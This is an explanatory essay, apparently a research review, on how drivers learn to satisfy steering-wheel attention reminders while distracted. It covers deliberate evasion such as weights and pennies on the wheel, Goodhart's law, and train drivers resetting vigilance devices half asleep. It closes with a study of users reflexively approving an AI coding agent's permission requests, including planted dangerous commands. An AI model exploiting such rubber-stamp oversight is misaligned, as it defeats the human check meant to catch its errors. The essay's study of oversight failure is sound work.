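In the trial, only Group A's hands-off spells look like learned timing. They averaged 5.4 seconds in the first half and 11.1 seconds in the second, as one would expect if drivers were learning how long they had before the car reacted. But the hands-off time was only 6.2% of an hour, which is under four minutes, or about 20 spells. The spells varied enormously in length, and without the timing of the reminders, nobody can tell whether they ended just before an alert, just after one, or for some unrelated reason.

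### A hand on the wheel and a phone in the other

Group C is the hardest of the three to interpret. Its nine drivers did about four-fifths of all the Pilot Assist driving in the trial, so their figures rest on much more data. They had the strongest reminder, and they took both hands off the wheel for only about four seconds at a time. Yet they spent a third of their time with Pilot Assist on visual-manual tasks, and did so from the first fortnight.

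A driver can satisfy the sensor with one hand and hold a phone in the other, so a reminder can get hands onto the wheel without stopping other distractions. The new reminder may not fully explain why drivers kept a hand on the wheel, though. Group B's drivers had the older, weaker reminder and practically never took both hands off, so a strong reminder wasn't necessary for that. The updates had also let drivers steer a little themselves without the lane centering cutting out, and Volvo's representatives thought that this, along with the more noticeable reminder, would explain group C's short spells.

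Spending a third of the time on tasks may also have been less serious than it sounds. Over all of group C's driving, with and without automation, the most common visual-manual activity was holding a phone, at 9.0% of the time, while manipulating one took up 0.5%. The group also spent 9.4% of its time in hands-free voice conversations, and some of the people holding phones may have been talking on speakerphone. The visual-manual category also includes pressing buttons on the steering wheel, so a driver who adjusted the set speed for a slower truck may have counted as distracted. These figures don't show that holding a phone is harmless, but they suggest that drivers weren't reading messages for a third of the journey.

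The measure of hands off the wheel also has a weakness. One driver in group C sometimes steered with a leg, and Reagan and colleagues counted knees and legs as hands because they wanted to know whether a human was steering. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the coding, like the torque sensor, doesn't distinguish a knee from a hand. A driver who had learned to trigger the sensor with a knee would be coded as holding the wheel.

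The groups also differed in ways unrelated to software. Reagan and colleagues recruited the first 20 drivers from people who commuted five days a week with at least half an hour of highway each way. For the last nine, they asked for 100 highway miles a week over three or four days of commuting. Group C drove 74 hours on limited-access roads, compared with 36 for group A and 29 for group B. The trainers of groups A and B worked largely from Volvo's scripts, which stressed the system's limits, whereas group C heard about the system's benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it before trying it. Watching an expert use the system successfully may well lead drivers to trust it sooner. Massachusetts was also moving towards a ban on handheld phones, which it enacted in 2019, and Reagan and colleagues think news coverage may have made groups B and C more careful about phone use.

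Reagan told IIHS that he couldn't say for sure whether the software explained the differences, and that his takeaway was that drivers in all three groups were more distracted with the technology. That holds for each group on at least one measure. For all visual-manual tasks combined, however, only group B did significantly more with Pilot Assist than without it in the last two weeks, and group C did so only in the first two weeks. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that group C relaxed early because its drivers spent so much time on the roads where the system works well.

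The table also shows that drivers in groups A and C did more visual-manual tasks as the month went on when they drove with no automation, and the increase was statistically significant in both groups. This can't be a response to attention reminders. People get used to a borrowed car, learn where the buttons are, and perhaps forget about the cameras.

### One day a week without automation

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues at the University of Utah gave 30 people with no experience of partial automation one of five car models to commute in for six to eight weeks (*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, 2023). They asked the drivers to use the automation whenever they felt comfortable, except on one day a week, when they had to leave it off. The researchers could therefore compare each driver with and without automation, in the same car and on the same commute. The Volvo drivers,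 by contrast, had chosen when to switch Pilot Assist on, so their automated miles may simply have been the easier ones.

The cars' warnings became more frequent over the weeks. This is the closest match an independent team has found to the Autopilot result, and it came from a mixed fleet. However, while warnings in these cars often concern the driver's hands or eyes, some ask the driver to take over because conditions are poor, so the number could rise without anyone neglecting the wheel. Also, 14 of the 30 drivers were in Teslas, so part of the agreement may come from studying the same product.

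Drivers also took on more secondary tasks as their familiarity grew, whether or not the automation was on. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) reported this in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American motor clubs support. They conclude that the extra tasks may not be a direct result of over-reliance on the system, but they take the rise in warnings as a sign that drivers were more relaxed about supervising the automation.

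The journal article and Part 2 of the AAA report describe the same commuting study, so their agreement is not additional evidence. Cooper and colleagues describe their article as a subset of a larger project with surveys and two on-road test sessions, which are the other parts of the AAA report.

The result doesn't fit well with the idea that partial automation itself makes drivers do other things. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, proposed from two earlier naturalistic datasets that drivers go through a learning phase, in which they hesitate to do anything unusual, and then settle in and become more willing to divert attention to other tasks. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody had shown these phases in a single study. The drivers in their own study did settle in, but apparently they were getting used to the car and the commute as much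 as to the automation.

Still, 30 drivers are too few to rule out a modest effect of the automation. The test sessions, in which a researcher rode along, did show a pattern specific to the automation. At first, drivers paid more attention to the road environment with it on than when driving manually. After the six to eight weeks, their attention with it on had dropped on the simpler of two highways. Recordings of brain activity showed no such decline, so the evidence is mixed even within the same project.

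### Learned timing, or only more distraction

Among these studies, only Atwood and colleagues directly claim that drivers learn the timing of reminders, which they describe as an internal timer. The Virginia Tech project gives this claim little support. A few drivers experimented in their first week, but there was no lasting change in how fast anyone responded. The claim may still be true of cars whose delay is always the same, since that should be easy to learn, but Autopilot's delay varies.

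There is better evidence that drivers set off more warnings as they get used to a system. The Autopilot and Utah studies both found this, in small samples. The increase could equally mean that drivers use the first reminder as a cue or that they have stopped worrying about it. Cooper and colleagues designed their study to count warnings, not to time drivers' responses, so the most direct sign of gaming, letting go of the wheel again as soon as the icon disappears, still comes only from the 14 Model 3 drivers.

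The Volvo trial is evidence of more distraction, but the evidence that distraction grew over the month is weak in groups A and B, and group C showed no growth. The trial may also understate what happens in other cars. Reagan and colleagues note that Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) found a much higher proportion of hands-free driving among Tesla owners. Owners have had the most time to learn how their reminders work, whereas the Virginia Tech, Volvo and Utah drivers were all in their first four to eight weeks with borrowed cars.

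## Why do drivers settle for the least the car will accept?

A driver who picks up a phone on a quiet motorway immediately gets a message to read and a brief break from the boredom of supervising the car. In the Autopilot study, Mueller and colleagues cite phone habits that resemble addiction and the need for stimulation on an easy road as reasons why people multitask. A crash is the serious consequence, but it is rare. The consequence drivers regularly experience is the car's own reaction, which starts with a silent icon and only becomes unpleasant later.

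The best evidence on how drivers feel about these reactions comes from the survey that the Autopilot researchers relied on. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 Americans by phone and online in 2021. All regularly used Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist or Autopilot in their own cars.

| | Super Cruise (200 users) | ProPILOT Assist (202) | Autopilot (202) |
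|---|---|---|---|
| Text at least sometimes, system on / off | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Think texting is safe, system on / off | 60% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 32% / 3% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, on / off | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| At least somewhat annoyed by reminders (of those who had received one) | 18% | 18% | 22% |
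| At least somewhat annoyed by lockouts (of those who had had one) | 54% | no lockout | 54% |

About half the Super Cruise and Autopilot users who had received reminders said the reminders did not annoy them at all. Lockouts bothered more people, but only 5% or 6% of those who had been through one called it extremely annoying. The difference between the first and last stages is therefore smaller than the later paper's phrase "far more aversive" suggests. Annoyance is also only a rough measure of the burden on drivers, and about 20 respondents took "lockout" to mean any time the system switched off, for instance in bad weather.

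The automation also makes the other task more rewarding. About 56% of Super Cruise users and 46% of Autopilot users said they could text better with the system on, compared with 17% of ProPILOT Assist users. Part of the difference between driving with and without the system may come from the roads, since people mostly use these systems on easy highways, where they might text more anyway. The owners also differed, as the Cadillac owners were older and mostly answered by phone, while two-thirds of the Tesla owners answered online. Some people may not have answered carefully, since 6% of the Tesla owners said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system *off*.

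Drivers gain little by doing exactly what Tesla asks. They can still get reminders if they keep a hand still on the wheel, and Autopilot's lane centering switches off if they steer with more than a fairly small force. ProPILOT Assist, by contrast, stays on while the driver steers, and 38% of its users had never had a reminder. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, and 63 described driving with one hand. Some did so for comfort, and others because the weight of two hands might switch the system off. One man said he kept a hand on "just enough to satisfy the torquing requirement".

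### What fixed intervals teach

In a fixed-interval schedule, one of the reward schedules that Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner catalogued in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), an animal gets food for the first lever press after a set time, say 60 seconds, and then the clock restarts. Earlier presses do nothing, and the animal gets no signal of how much time has passed. As *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* explains, the animal is free to press in any pattern, yet after a few hours most species pause after the food and then press faster and faster as the interval runs out. *Effects of neonatal inhalation exposure to ultrafine carbon particles*, a toxicology study that used a 60-second schedule to test learning in mice, describes how the mice begin by pressing evenly through the interval and, over the sessions, shift their presses towards the end.

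An attention reminder sets up a similar schedule. If a driver tugs the wheel before the icon appears, she sees no effect, but if she tugs it afterwards, the icon vanishes. Early tugs therefore go unrewarded, as far as she can see, and one would expect them to die out while tugs that follow the icon persist. Drivers don't have to plan this, since practice with such a schedule tends to produce the same pattern in mice.

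The parallel is imperfect in two ways. First, an early press gets the animal nothing, but an early tug restarts the car's timer, so a driver who understood the system could avoid the icon altogether. She would have to judge the time herself, though, and the error in such judgments grows roughly in proportion to the interval. To stay safely ahead of a 30-second limit, she might have to act after 20 seconds, and people absorbed in a message judge time poorly. Second, the icon appears when a tug is needed, so the driver doesn't have to keep time.

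Mueller and colleagues suggested in their survey that regular users had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated. As support, they cited an experiment in which researchers trained novice drivers to limit how long they looked inside the car. That experiment shows that people can learn such a limit when taught, but not whether they can pick one up from an icon whose delay keeps changing.

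The idea that drivers minimize effort and annoyance also fails, in its simplest form, to explain why the Autopilot drivers usually cleared the icon in about three seconds. If the icon itself didn't bother them, they would do best to ignore it until just before the first tone, up to about 15 seconds later. They probably don't wait because it saves so little effort. If the icon returns 30 seconds after each tug, leaving it for 13 seconds instead of three would save nearly one tug in four, and a tug is hardly any effort. But the timing varies, so a driver who waits may hear a tone, and in rare cases the car goes straight to the lockout. A driver who can't tell exactly when the car will escalate does better to respond well before it might.

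### A reminder cycle, worked through

The following example illustrates how little supervision this habit could involve. It assumes a 30-second delay before the icon appears, because Mueller and colleagues don't report a fixed delay and Autopilot's varies. The other numbers are averages from their study, but they come from different sets of reminders, so it's possible that no single driver behaved this way.

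Suppose the icon appears and the driver puts a hand on the wheel 2.6 seconds later. At 3.1 seconds, the sensor registers a tug and the icon vanishes. The driver lets go 1.6 seconds after that. Because the sensor doesn't detect a resting hand, the car's timer restarts at the tug, and the next icon appears 30 seconds later.

- One full cycle lasts 30 + 3.1 = 33.1 seconds.
- The hand is on the wheel for 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 seconds of it.
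- 2.1 ÷ 33.1 is about 6%.

This driver passes every check and never hears a tone, but has a hand on the wheel only 6% of the time, although Tesla's instructions call for 100%. Over 1,000 miles at 65 miles per hour, the driver has a hand on the wheel for about one hour out of a little over 15.

The same arithmetic limits how common the pattern could have been. A driver who repeated the cycle without a break would see about 1,700 first reminders per 1,000 miles. In week 4 the estimated rate was 331. Even if all of those reminders came from such cycles, the cycles would account for only a fifth of the driving. Since 43% of the reminders that week came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, about a ninth is a better guess.

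These shares depend on the assumed delay of 30 seconds. They would be roughly half as large with a 15-second delay and nearly twice as large with a 60-second one. The delay would have to be more than two and a half minutes for the cycle to fill all of the driving. So the typical driver in the study held the wheel, or at least moved it often enough, for most of the month's driving, and did only the minimum in some stretches.

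### Deliberate evasion

A driver who does the minimum may be cheating on purpose, acting out of habit, trusting the car too much, or no longer taking the reminder seriously.

Some drivers cheat. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues asked people who had been doing something else when a reminder came whether they had ever done anything to stop the reminders so they could carry on. Only 2% of Super Cruise users and 6% of each of the other groups said yes, about 17 people in total. Their methods included strapping a water bottle to the wheel and briefly touching the wheel to set off the sensor. The second is hard to distinguish from ordinary minimal compliance. The 6% among Tesla owners is also weak evidence, because it is no larger than the share who claimed to sleep at the wheel when driving without automation.

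Nordhoff and colleagues heard much more about evasion. Twenty-one of their 103 interviewees described driving hands-free for longer than the system allows by putting a weight or a knee on the wheel. One attached a tungsten bar with Velcro. Another found that a small purse holding 150 pennies would trigger the sensor without switching Autopilot off. A third described nodding off briefly after 17 or 18 hours of driving, then deciding to take the weight off.

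These people knew what the check was for and went to some trouble to defeat it. They are a poor guide to how common this is, because the researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of the interviewees were men. Nordhoff and colleagues also say they did not systematically examine which behaviours were knowing violations. Using a purse full of pennies to defeat the check is clearly deliberate, but resting a hand lightly on the wheel may not be.

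### Habit

In psychology, a habit is a response that a cue triggers without the person thinking it over. The Autopilot drivers let go of the wheel sooner as the month went on, which resembles a routine becoming habitual with practice.

A driver who was calculating the minimum effort would look the same on video, though. Mueller and colleagues could have asked drivers for their reasons, since each participant was offered $80 for an interview after the drives, but their paper analyses the recordings.

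In their survey, Mueller and colleagues asked people who had been doing another task at the time of a reminder whether reminders had changed how often they did such things. Among Autopilot users, 36% said they now did them less often, 19% said more often, and 45% reported neither. Among Super Cruise users, 7% said less often, 10% said more often, and 83% reported neither. People might not change their behaviour because they deal with a reminder and forget it, but the results would look the same if they had decided that the reminder was wrong.

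The routine can continue even when the driver dozes off. One of the Tesla interviewees admitted that he had nodded off with Autopilot on, and said his hands were usually on the wheel when this happened, so the car did not detect it.

### Trust in the automation

Drivers may also stop supervising because the car keeps doing well. In the interviews, 46 people described becoming complacent with Autopilot. Nordhoff and colleagues define complacency as failing to monitor the system after it has proved reliable over time. One driver felt comfortable taking 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email on familiar roads. A driver who hit road debris while trusting the car too much said the fright made him pay attention again.

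The most useful evidence comes from the roughly four in five interviewees who had both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a trial version of Tesla's software that extended the automation to city streets and still required constant supervision. The beta made frequent mistakes, and one man counted 43 interventions in an 11-mile round trip. Interviewees said they watched it closely and gripped the wheel. Only two described driving hands-free with it for longer than the system allowed, compared with 21 for Autopilot. The people and the cars were the same, so a fondness for cheating can't fully explain the hands-free driving.

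It isn't a clean test of trust, however, because city streets demand more attention than highways whatever the software does. Tesla had also told these owners that it would collect their driving data to confirm that they could stay in the programme, so a lapse might have had worse consequences than a lockout.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the system's reliability directly in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. They had 45 people drive a simulated city commute five times, over 9 to 13 days, in a hands-free car that monitored their gaze. For 22 of them, the automation handled everything until a single failure at the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it also reached its limits five times in every drive and asked them to take over.

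Trust measured before each drive rose from the first session to the fourth and fifth, and it was lower overall in the group that encountered the limits. But that group already trusted the system less before its first drive, so the limits can't account for the whole gap. The two groups also took part about half a year apart. Drivers didn't watch the road less overall as their trust grew. They had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time in every drive, probably because the gaze monitor kept it there, though single glances away seemed to get a little longer. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, linked higher trust more directly to less monitoring and more attention to things like a tablet.

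The survey gives some reason to doubt that bad experiences keep trust in check. Among Autopilot users, 48% said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to step in, about twice the share among ProPILOT Assist users. Yet Autopilot users were more than three times as likely as ProPILOT Assist users to feel comfortable letting the car drive without watching. Trust may depend as much on how a system is presented and who buys it as on how often it fails.

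### Reminders that come when hands are on the wheel

Among the Autopilot owners who explained why they had been locked out, 12 said their hands had been off the wheel and nine said their hands had been on it. In the month-long study, Autopilot's first reminder was wrong half the time. People usually stop heeding an alarm that is wrong that often, so one might expect drivers to ignore these reminders.

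Drivers did not start ignoring the reminders. They responded to the icon as fast at the end of the month as at the beginning, and fewer reminders escalated. In the survey, 56% or 57% of each group called reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention, and drivers who had received reminders gave similar answers. The timing also doesn't fit the idea that false alarms led drivers to dismiss reminders, because false alarms became a smaller share of reminders over the same weeks in which drivers took their hands off more.

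Some interviewees had nonetheless lost respect for the check. One called it clumsy and said he would rather share the road with an attentive driver whose hands were off the wheel than with one resting a hand on it while reading email. Another clipped a weight to the wheel to stop what he called the nagging. Nordhoff and colleagues ask whether the steering-wheel requirement might be an "abuse" of automation, a human-factors term for designers imposing a system without thinking through its effect on users.

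False alarms may do harm by teaching drivers to treat the icon as just a request to tug the wheel. They were most common in the first week, when everyone was learning what the icon meant. A driver who was watching the road when one appeared had no lapse to correct, so tugging was the only response the icon could teach.

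## Is this an example of Goodhart's law?

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone uses it "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, quotes the line as the origin of Goodhart's law. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. A central bank may notice that the money supply rises and falls with spending, then find that this pattern breaks down once it tries to control spending through the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997, in an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

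Strathern's "target" is the score that people try to hit. In a partially automated car, that would be wheel movement, the proxy, rather than the designers' goal of a driver who is ready to act. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Drivers who have learned to satisfy a reminder might get no benefit from it, or they might supervise worse than they would without it.

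### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure is the mildest form. A proxy that correlates imperfectly with the goal will sometimes pick out the wrong cases. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball coach who chooses players by height alone. A torque sensor has this fault from the start, because it sends reminders to attentive drivers who hold the wheel too still and none to inattentive drivers who keep moving it. But this error involves no learning, so it can't explain why drivers' behaviour changed over a month.

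Extremal failure happens when someone pushes the proxy far outside the range in which it used to track the goal. Drivers who do the minimum the car will accept don't do this. The nearest case is the Tesla owner who hangs a weight on the wheel and drives for hours without a reminder. Attentive drivers get reminders fairly often, so a long trip with no reminders may be a worse sign than one with an average number.

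Causal failure is the type of Goodhart's law that fits best. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as a case in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing one may not change the other. Attentive drivers move the wheel because they are steering or ready to steer, but a reminder can prompt the movement without the attention. A driver can clear the icon by tugging the wheel while reading a message. In the Autopilot study, Model 3 drivers put their hands back on the wheel a little more after a first reminder, but they went on with their other tasks almost as much as before.

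Adversarial failure requires someone who games the proxy to reach their own goal. All drivers have goals of their own, such as answering a message, but only some deliberately try to beat the check, for example by clipping a weight to the wheel. The causal account is enough to explain a driver who tugs the wheel out of habit, because a tug is equally weak evidence of attention whether or not she means to deceive the car.

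### Rewarding only the part that can be measured

The causal account explains how a tug on the steering wheel can be counted as attention, but not what happens to the attention that nobody measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a general answer in a 1991 paper on jobs with several parts. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for instance, teachers may spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

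Their argument turns on how much the parts of the job compete. Suppose a worker has one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the employer pays a bonus for the measured one. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of a unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Let C₂₂ be the amount by which each extra unit of unmeasured effort makes the next one more burdensome, and C₁₂ the amount by which an extra unit of measured effort does the same. The worker will keep the burden of the unmeasured task where it was, so each extra unit of measured effort drives out C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort. The employer's net gain is then

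B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

If a unit of measured effort is worth 10, a unit of unmeasured effort is worth 30, and each added unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the employer loses 5 per added unit (10 − 15 = −5). The employer would do better to pay a flat salary with no bonus.

The measured task is to register on the sensor, and the unmeasured task is to watch the road. A tug takes about a second and hardly any effort, so C₁₂ is close to zero and the reminder shouldn't reduce supervision much, apart from prompting a brief glance at the display. But B₁ is also close to zero, because a tug has no safety value in itself. The driver watches the road about as much as she would have anyway, for her own reasons. So under the multitask argument, we should expect the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which the check stops helping.

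The Volvo drivers who had the strongest reminder look like an example of Goodhart's law. They did well on what the reminder measured, letting go of the wheel for only about four seconds at a time, but they spent a third of their automated driving on visual-manual tasks, which it didn't measure. They behaved this way from the first fortnight, though, so there is no decline to attribute to the reminder.

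### Escalated alerts fell while first reminders rose

The Autopilot data allow a more direct test. If Goodhart's law applies, the measure that carries a penalty should improve while the target stays the same or gets worse.

Escalated alerts penalize drivers, at first with a noise and eventually with the loss of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The rate of these alerts per mile fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth. Meanwhile, drivers spent more of the time around first reminders with both hands off the wheel and doing other things, although there is no good evidence that they looked at the road less. Lockouts almost disappeared, so a manufacturer that judged supervision by counting them might have concluded that its drivers had become much more careful.

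The first reminder is a silent icon that carries almost no penalty, so drivers had little reason to avoid it, and how often it appeared still reflected what they did with their hands. The rate of first reminders rose by 26%. They also became a more accurate sign that the driver had let go of the wheel, because a smaller share of them were false alarms.

This contrast is the best evidence that this is an example of Goodhart's law, because both measures come from the same sensor, the same 14 people and the same month. If drivers had simply become more or less attentive, the two measures should have risen or fallen together, since nearly every escalated alert starts as an ordinary first reminder that the driver doesn't answer. Had the same proportion of reminders escalated in week 4 as in week 1, the rate of escalated alerts would have risen from 4.2 per 1,000 Autopilot miles to about 5.3. Instead,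 it fell to 1.5. The obvious difference between the two measures is that escalated alerts have worse consequences for the driver, and these fell while first reminders rose.

Another result in the same study supports this. In Mueller and colleagues' model of escalation, the odds that a reminder would escalate fell by about 36% each week (confidence interval 12% to 53%) when the position of the driver's hands, the direction of their gaze and any secondary task were held constant. So drivers got better at stopping the sequence in some way that the annotators' coding doesn't capture. The most likely explanation is a better-judged tug, since the model uses shares of time, and a movement that takes a fraction of a second would barely affect those. However, the model was based on only 30 escalated alerts, and few of them can have come from the later weeks.

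### Other explanations

A single trend in attention can't explain the contrast, but two simultaneous trends could. People tend to trust a system more as they get used to it, which would raise the number of first reminders. They also learn what an unfamiliar icon means, which would lower the number of reminders that escalate. Neither change requires a driver to weigh a lockout against the convenience of a free hand.

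The learning explanation has some direct support. In most of the escalated alerts that annotators could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and some of these drivers may have been attentive but unaware that they had to tug it. Once they learned to tug, the penalised measure would have improved because it had misclassified them as inattentive, which is not an example of Goodhart's law.

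The study had no comparison group with the same icon but no tones or lockout. Such a group would separate these explanations, because if long unanswered reminders became rarer there too, the penalty would not be the reason.

The proxy also kept some of its value. Reminders were less likely to escalate when drivers spent more time with two hands on the wheel, but this is weak evidence about attention because the sensor responds to hands. Stronger evidence is that reminders escalated more often when drivers spent more time on non-driving tasks, which the sensor doesn't measure. An escalated alert was still a sign of distraction, even as it became rare. Strathern's wording, in which the measure "ceases to be a good measure", is too strong for this case.

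If the designers wanted to prevent long lapses, the penalty may have worked. Escalated sequences lasted 18 seconds on average, and drivers had far fewer of them by the end of the month. Mueller and colleagues take this drop as a sign that robust safeguards can lead to safer driving, and they describe the rise in short spells of disengagement as the other side of a trade-off. They don't use the term Goodhart's law in their September 2024 preprint, and they conclude that learning is neither good nor bad in itself.

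The Autopilot case therefore looks like a partial example of Goodhart's law. Drivers largely gave up the behaviour that brought a penalty and did more of what stopped just short of incurring one. People responding to the measure would be expected to do this, and the change may still have left them better off than having no penalty.

### Train drivers who reset the alarm half asleep

Railways started checking on lone drivers decades before carmakers did, so they have a longer record of how the checks fail. Early trains had a "dead man's" handle that the driver had to keep pressed down. Any heavy enough object could hold it down instead, much like the purse of pennies on a Tesla's steering wheel. The German Federal Railway replaced the handle with a device called the SIFA, which Peter, Fuchs and colleagues at the University of Marburg examined in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983).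 The driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If he doesn't, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5, and the emergency brake comes on at 35. The railway regarded correct operation as a guarantee that the driver was alert.

Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 drivers. Drowsiness was fairly common, while earlier research on a very large sample had found that emergency stops were extremely rare. Some interviewees described drivers who had closed their eyes or begun to snore but still operated the SIFA device a few times before the horn first sounded. They said it took a couple of days to operate the device "instinctively", and that after several months it was second nature.

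Most train drivers released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp came on, while the Model 3 drivers generally waited for the icon. This is probably because waiting for a warning is comfortable only when it comes well before the penalty. A train driver who waits for the lamp has five seconds before an emergency stop, whereas Autopilot allowed up to 15 seconds of silence before the first tone.

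The Marburg group then put people in a dark, soundproof chamber for 160 minutes with a SIFA pedal and recorded their brain waves. In one recording, the slow waves of deep drowsiness and light sleep persisted while the subject kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds, so the device never gave a warning. The subjects' brain activity sped up briefly around each release and then slowed again, which showed that they were waking for a moment to operate the pedal and then drifting off, rather than pressing it in their sleep.

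This refines the causal account of Goodhart's law. People were somewhat alert when they performed the required action, but only for a few seconds and apparently only enough to perform it. The evidence is thin. Peter and colleagues presented sample recordings, which they said didn't allow general conclusions, and their subjects had their eyes closed and no train to drive. But in an earlier experiment, the group fitted a simulated SIFA in a car and had people drive monotonous routes at night. Brain waves and blinks showed that they were becoming drowsy, and their driving deteriorated markedly, yet even those with no training still operated the device satisfactorily.

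Accident investigators have found the same thing on real trains. At Beresfield, New South Wales, in October 1997, a coal train passed a caution signal and then a stop signal and hit a stationary train. Someone in the cab had acknowledged the vigilance device twice between the two signals. An independent inquiry, whose report the Australian Transport Safety Bureau hosts, thought the driver had probably been in a state in which people can do simple, familiar tasks but can't respond quickly to anything more demanding. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) reviewed this type of device in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* and concluded that crews could operate it largely without conscious attention.

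ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) describes a similar collision at Jumperkine, Western Australia, in December 2019, in which a driver died. He had driven for more than two hours past 33 green signals in a row. In the six minutes or so before he passed the stop signal at 72 km/h, he touched no control except the vigilance button, which he last pressed about 20 seconds before the signal. ATSB concluded that he was probably fatigued. It also cited US investigators of a 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, who had described such resets as "nearly reflexive".

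The clearest record comes from a train collision at Port Hedland, Western Australia, in March 2024. The driver of a loaded iron ore train set off to move up behind a stationary train and remembered nothing after that until the impact. His locomotive's vigilance device ran on a 90-second cycle, with a flashing light at 70 seconds, a rising tone from 75 and the emergency brake at 90. ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) gives the times he reset the device.

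| Time | Seconds into the cycle at reset | Distance to the train ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 04:33:28 | 80 | 543 m |
| 04:34:49 | 78 | 472 m |
| 04:36:08 | 79 | 304 m |
| 04:37:28 | 80 | 47 m |
| 04:37:42 | collision at 12 km/h | 0 m |

Nobody was hurt. The driver had more than 30 years' experience, and he had slept badly for days because he was afraid of spider bites. The ATSB found that he had acknowledged all four alerts without being aware of it.

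The split between penalised and unpenalised measures appears here too. The penalty, an emergency stop, never occurred. But there is no penalty for answering late if the driver answers before the brakes come on, and response times did change. At the start of the Jumperkine journey, the driver usually pressed the button while only the light was showing. In the last 35 minutes he mostly waited for the sound. At Port Hedland, the driver answered one alert during the light-only stage about an hour before the collision, and every later one after the tone had started. Neither device acted on these delays, although they were a warning sign on both trains.

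Unlike the car drivers, the train drivers in these cases weren't trying to do something else. They were exhausted, and the habit continued after their attention had gone. So the proxy can fail for causal reasons with no adversary involved. No one would call this cheating, but it still counts as gaming under the definition used for cars, which leaves out intent.

Accident reports are also one-sided, because investigators look into collisions in which the device failed, not nights when a horn woke a driver in time. The best counter-evidence is a simulator study published by the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the US rail safety regulator, which tested whether locomotive engineers become less responsive to repeated sounds in the cab. The researchers didn't observe this. They tested only a few engineers, though, and a quick response to a sound isn't the same as attention to the track,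 since the Port Hedland driver responded every time.

Railways have long known about the weakness and have been slow to fix it. After a collision at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, US officials funded research into a device that dozing engineers couldn't reset. The contractor withdrew because it saw no market for the technology, according to a 1999 letter from the NTSB. The Beresfield inquiry recommended requiring drivers to give specific responses at random. Pacific National, which operated the Jumperkine train, received similar advice from its own investigators after a driver who was probably asleep passed a stop signal in August 2019. It hadn't yet acted on the advice when the Jumperkine driver died that December. BHP, which ran the Port Hedland trains, proposed random intervals and varied inputs after its own collision.

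Random timing helps against a driver who taps to a rhythm, and an operator quoted in ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* defends it as a way to prevent a "muscle memory approach". It probably wouldn't have helped at Port Hedland, where the driver waited for the tone each time and could have done so at any interval. Requiring a different action each time seems more promising, because a half-asleep driver would have to work out which one was needed.

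Cameras have a similar problem. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed camera on nine passenger locomotive engineers in a simulator. It often lost sight of their faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up. They did this more as they grew tired, so the measurement became less reliable as they became more likely to need it.

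### AI agents and AI training

People who supervise AI agents seem to develop a similar reflex, clicking to let the work continue much as drivers tug the wheel to make the icon go away. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, although they reject 39% of the agent's plans. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one planted command, so the decline compares different people, and they had little to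 lose in a test environment. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

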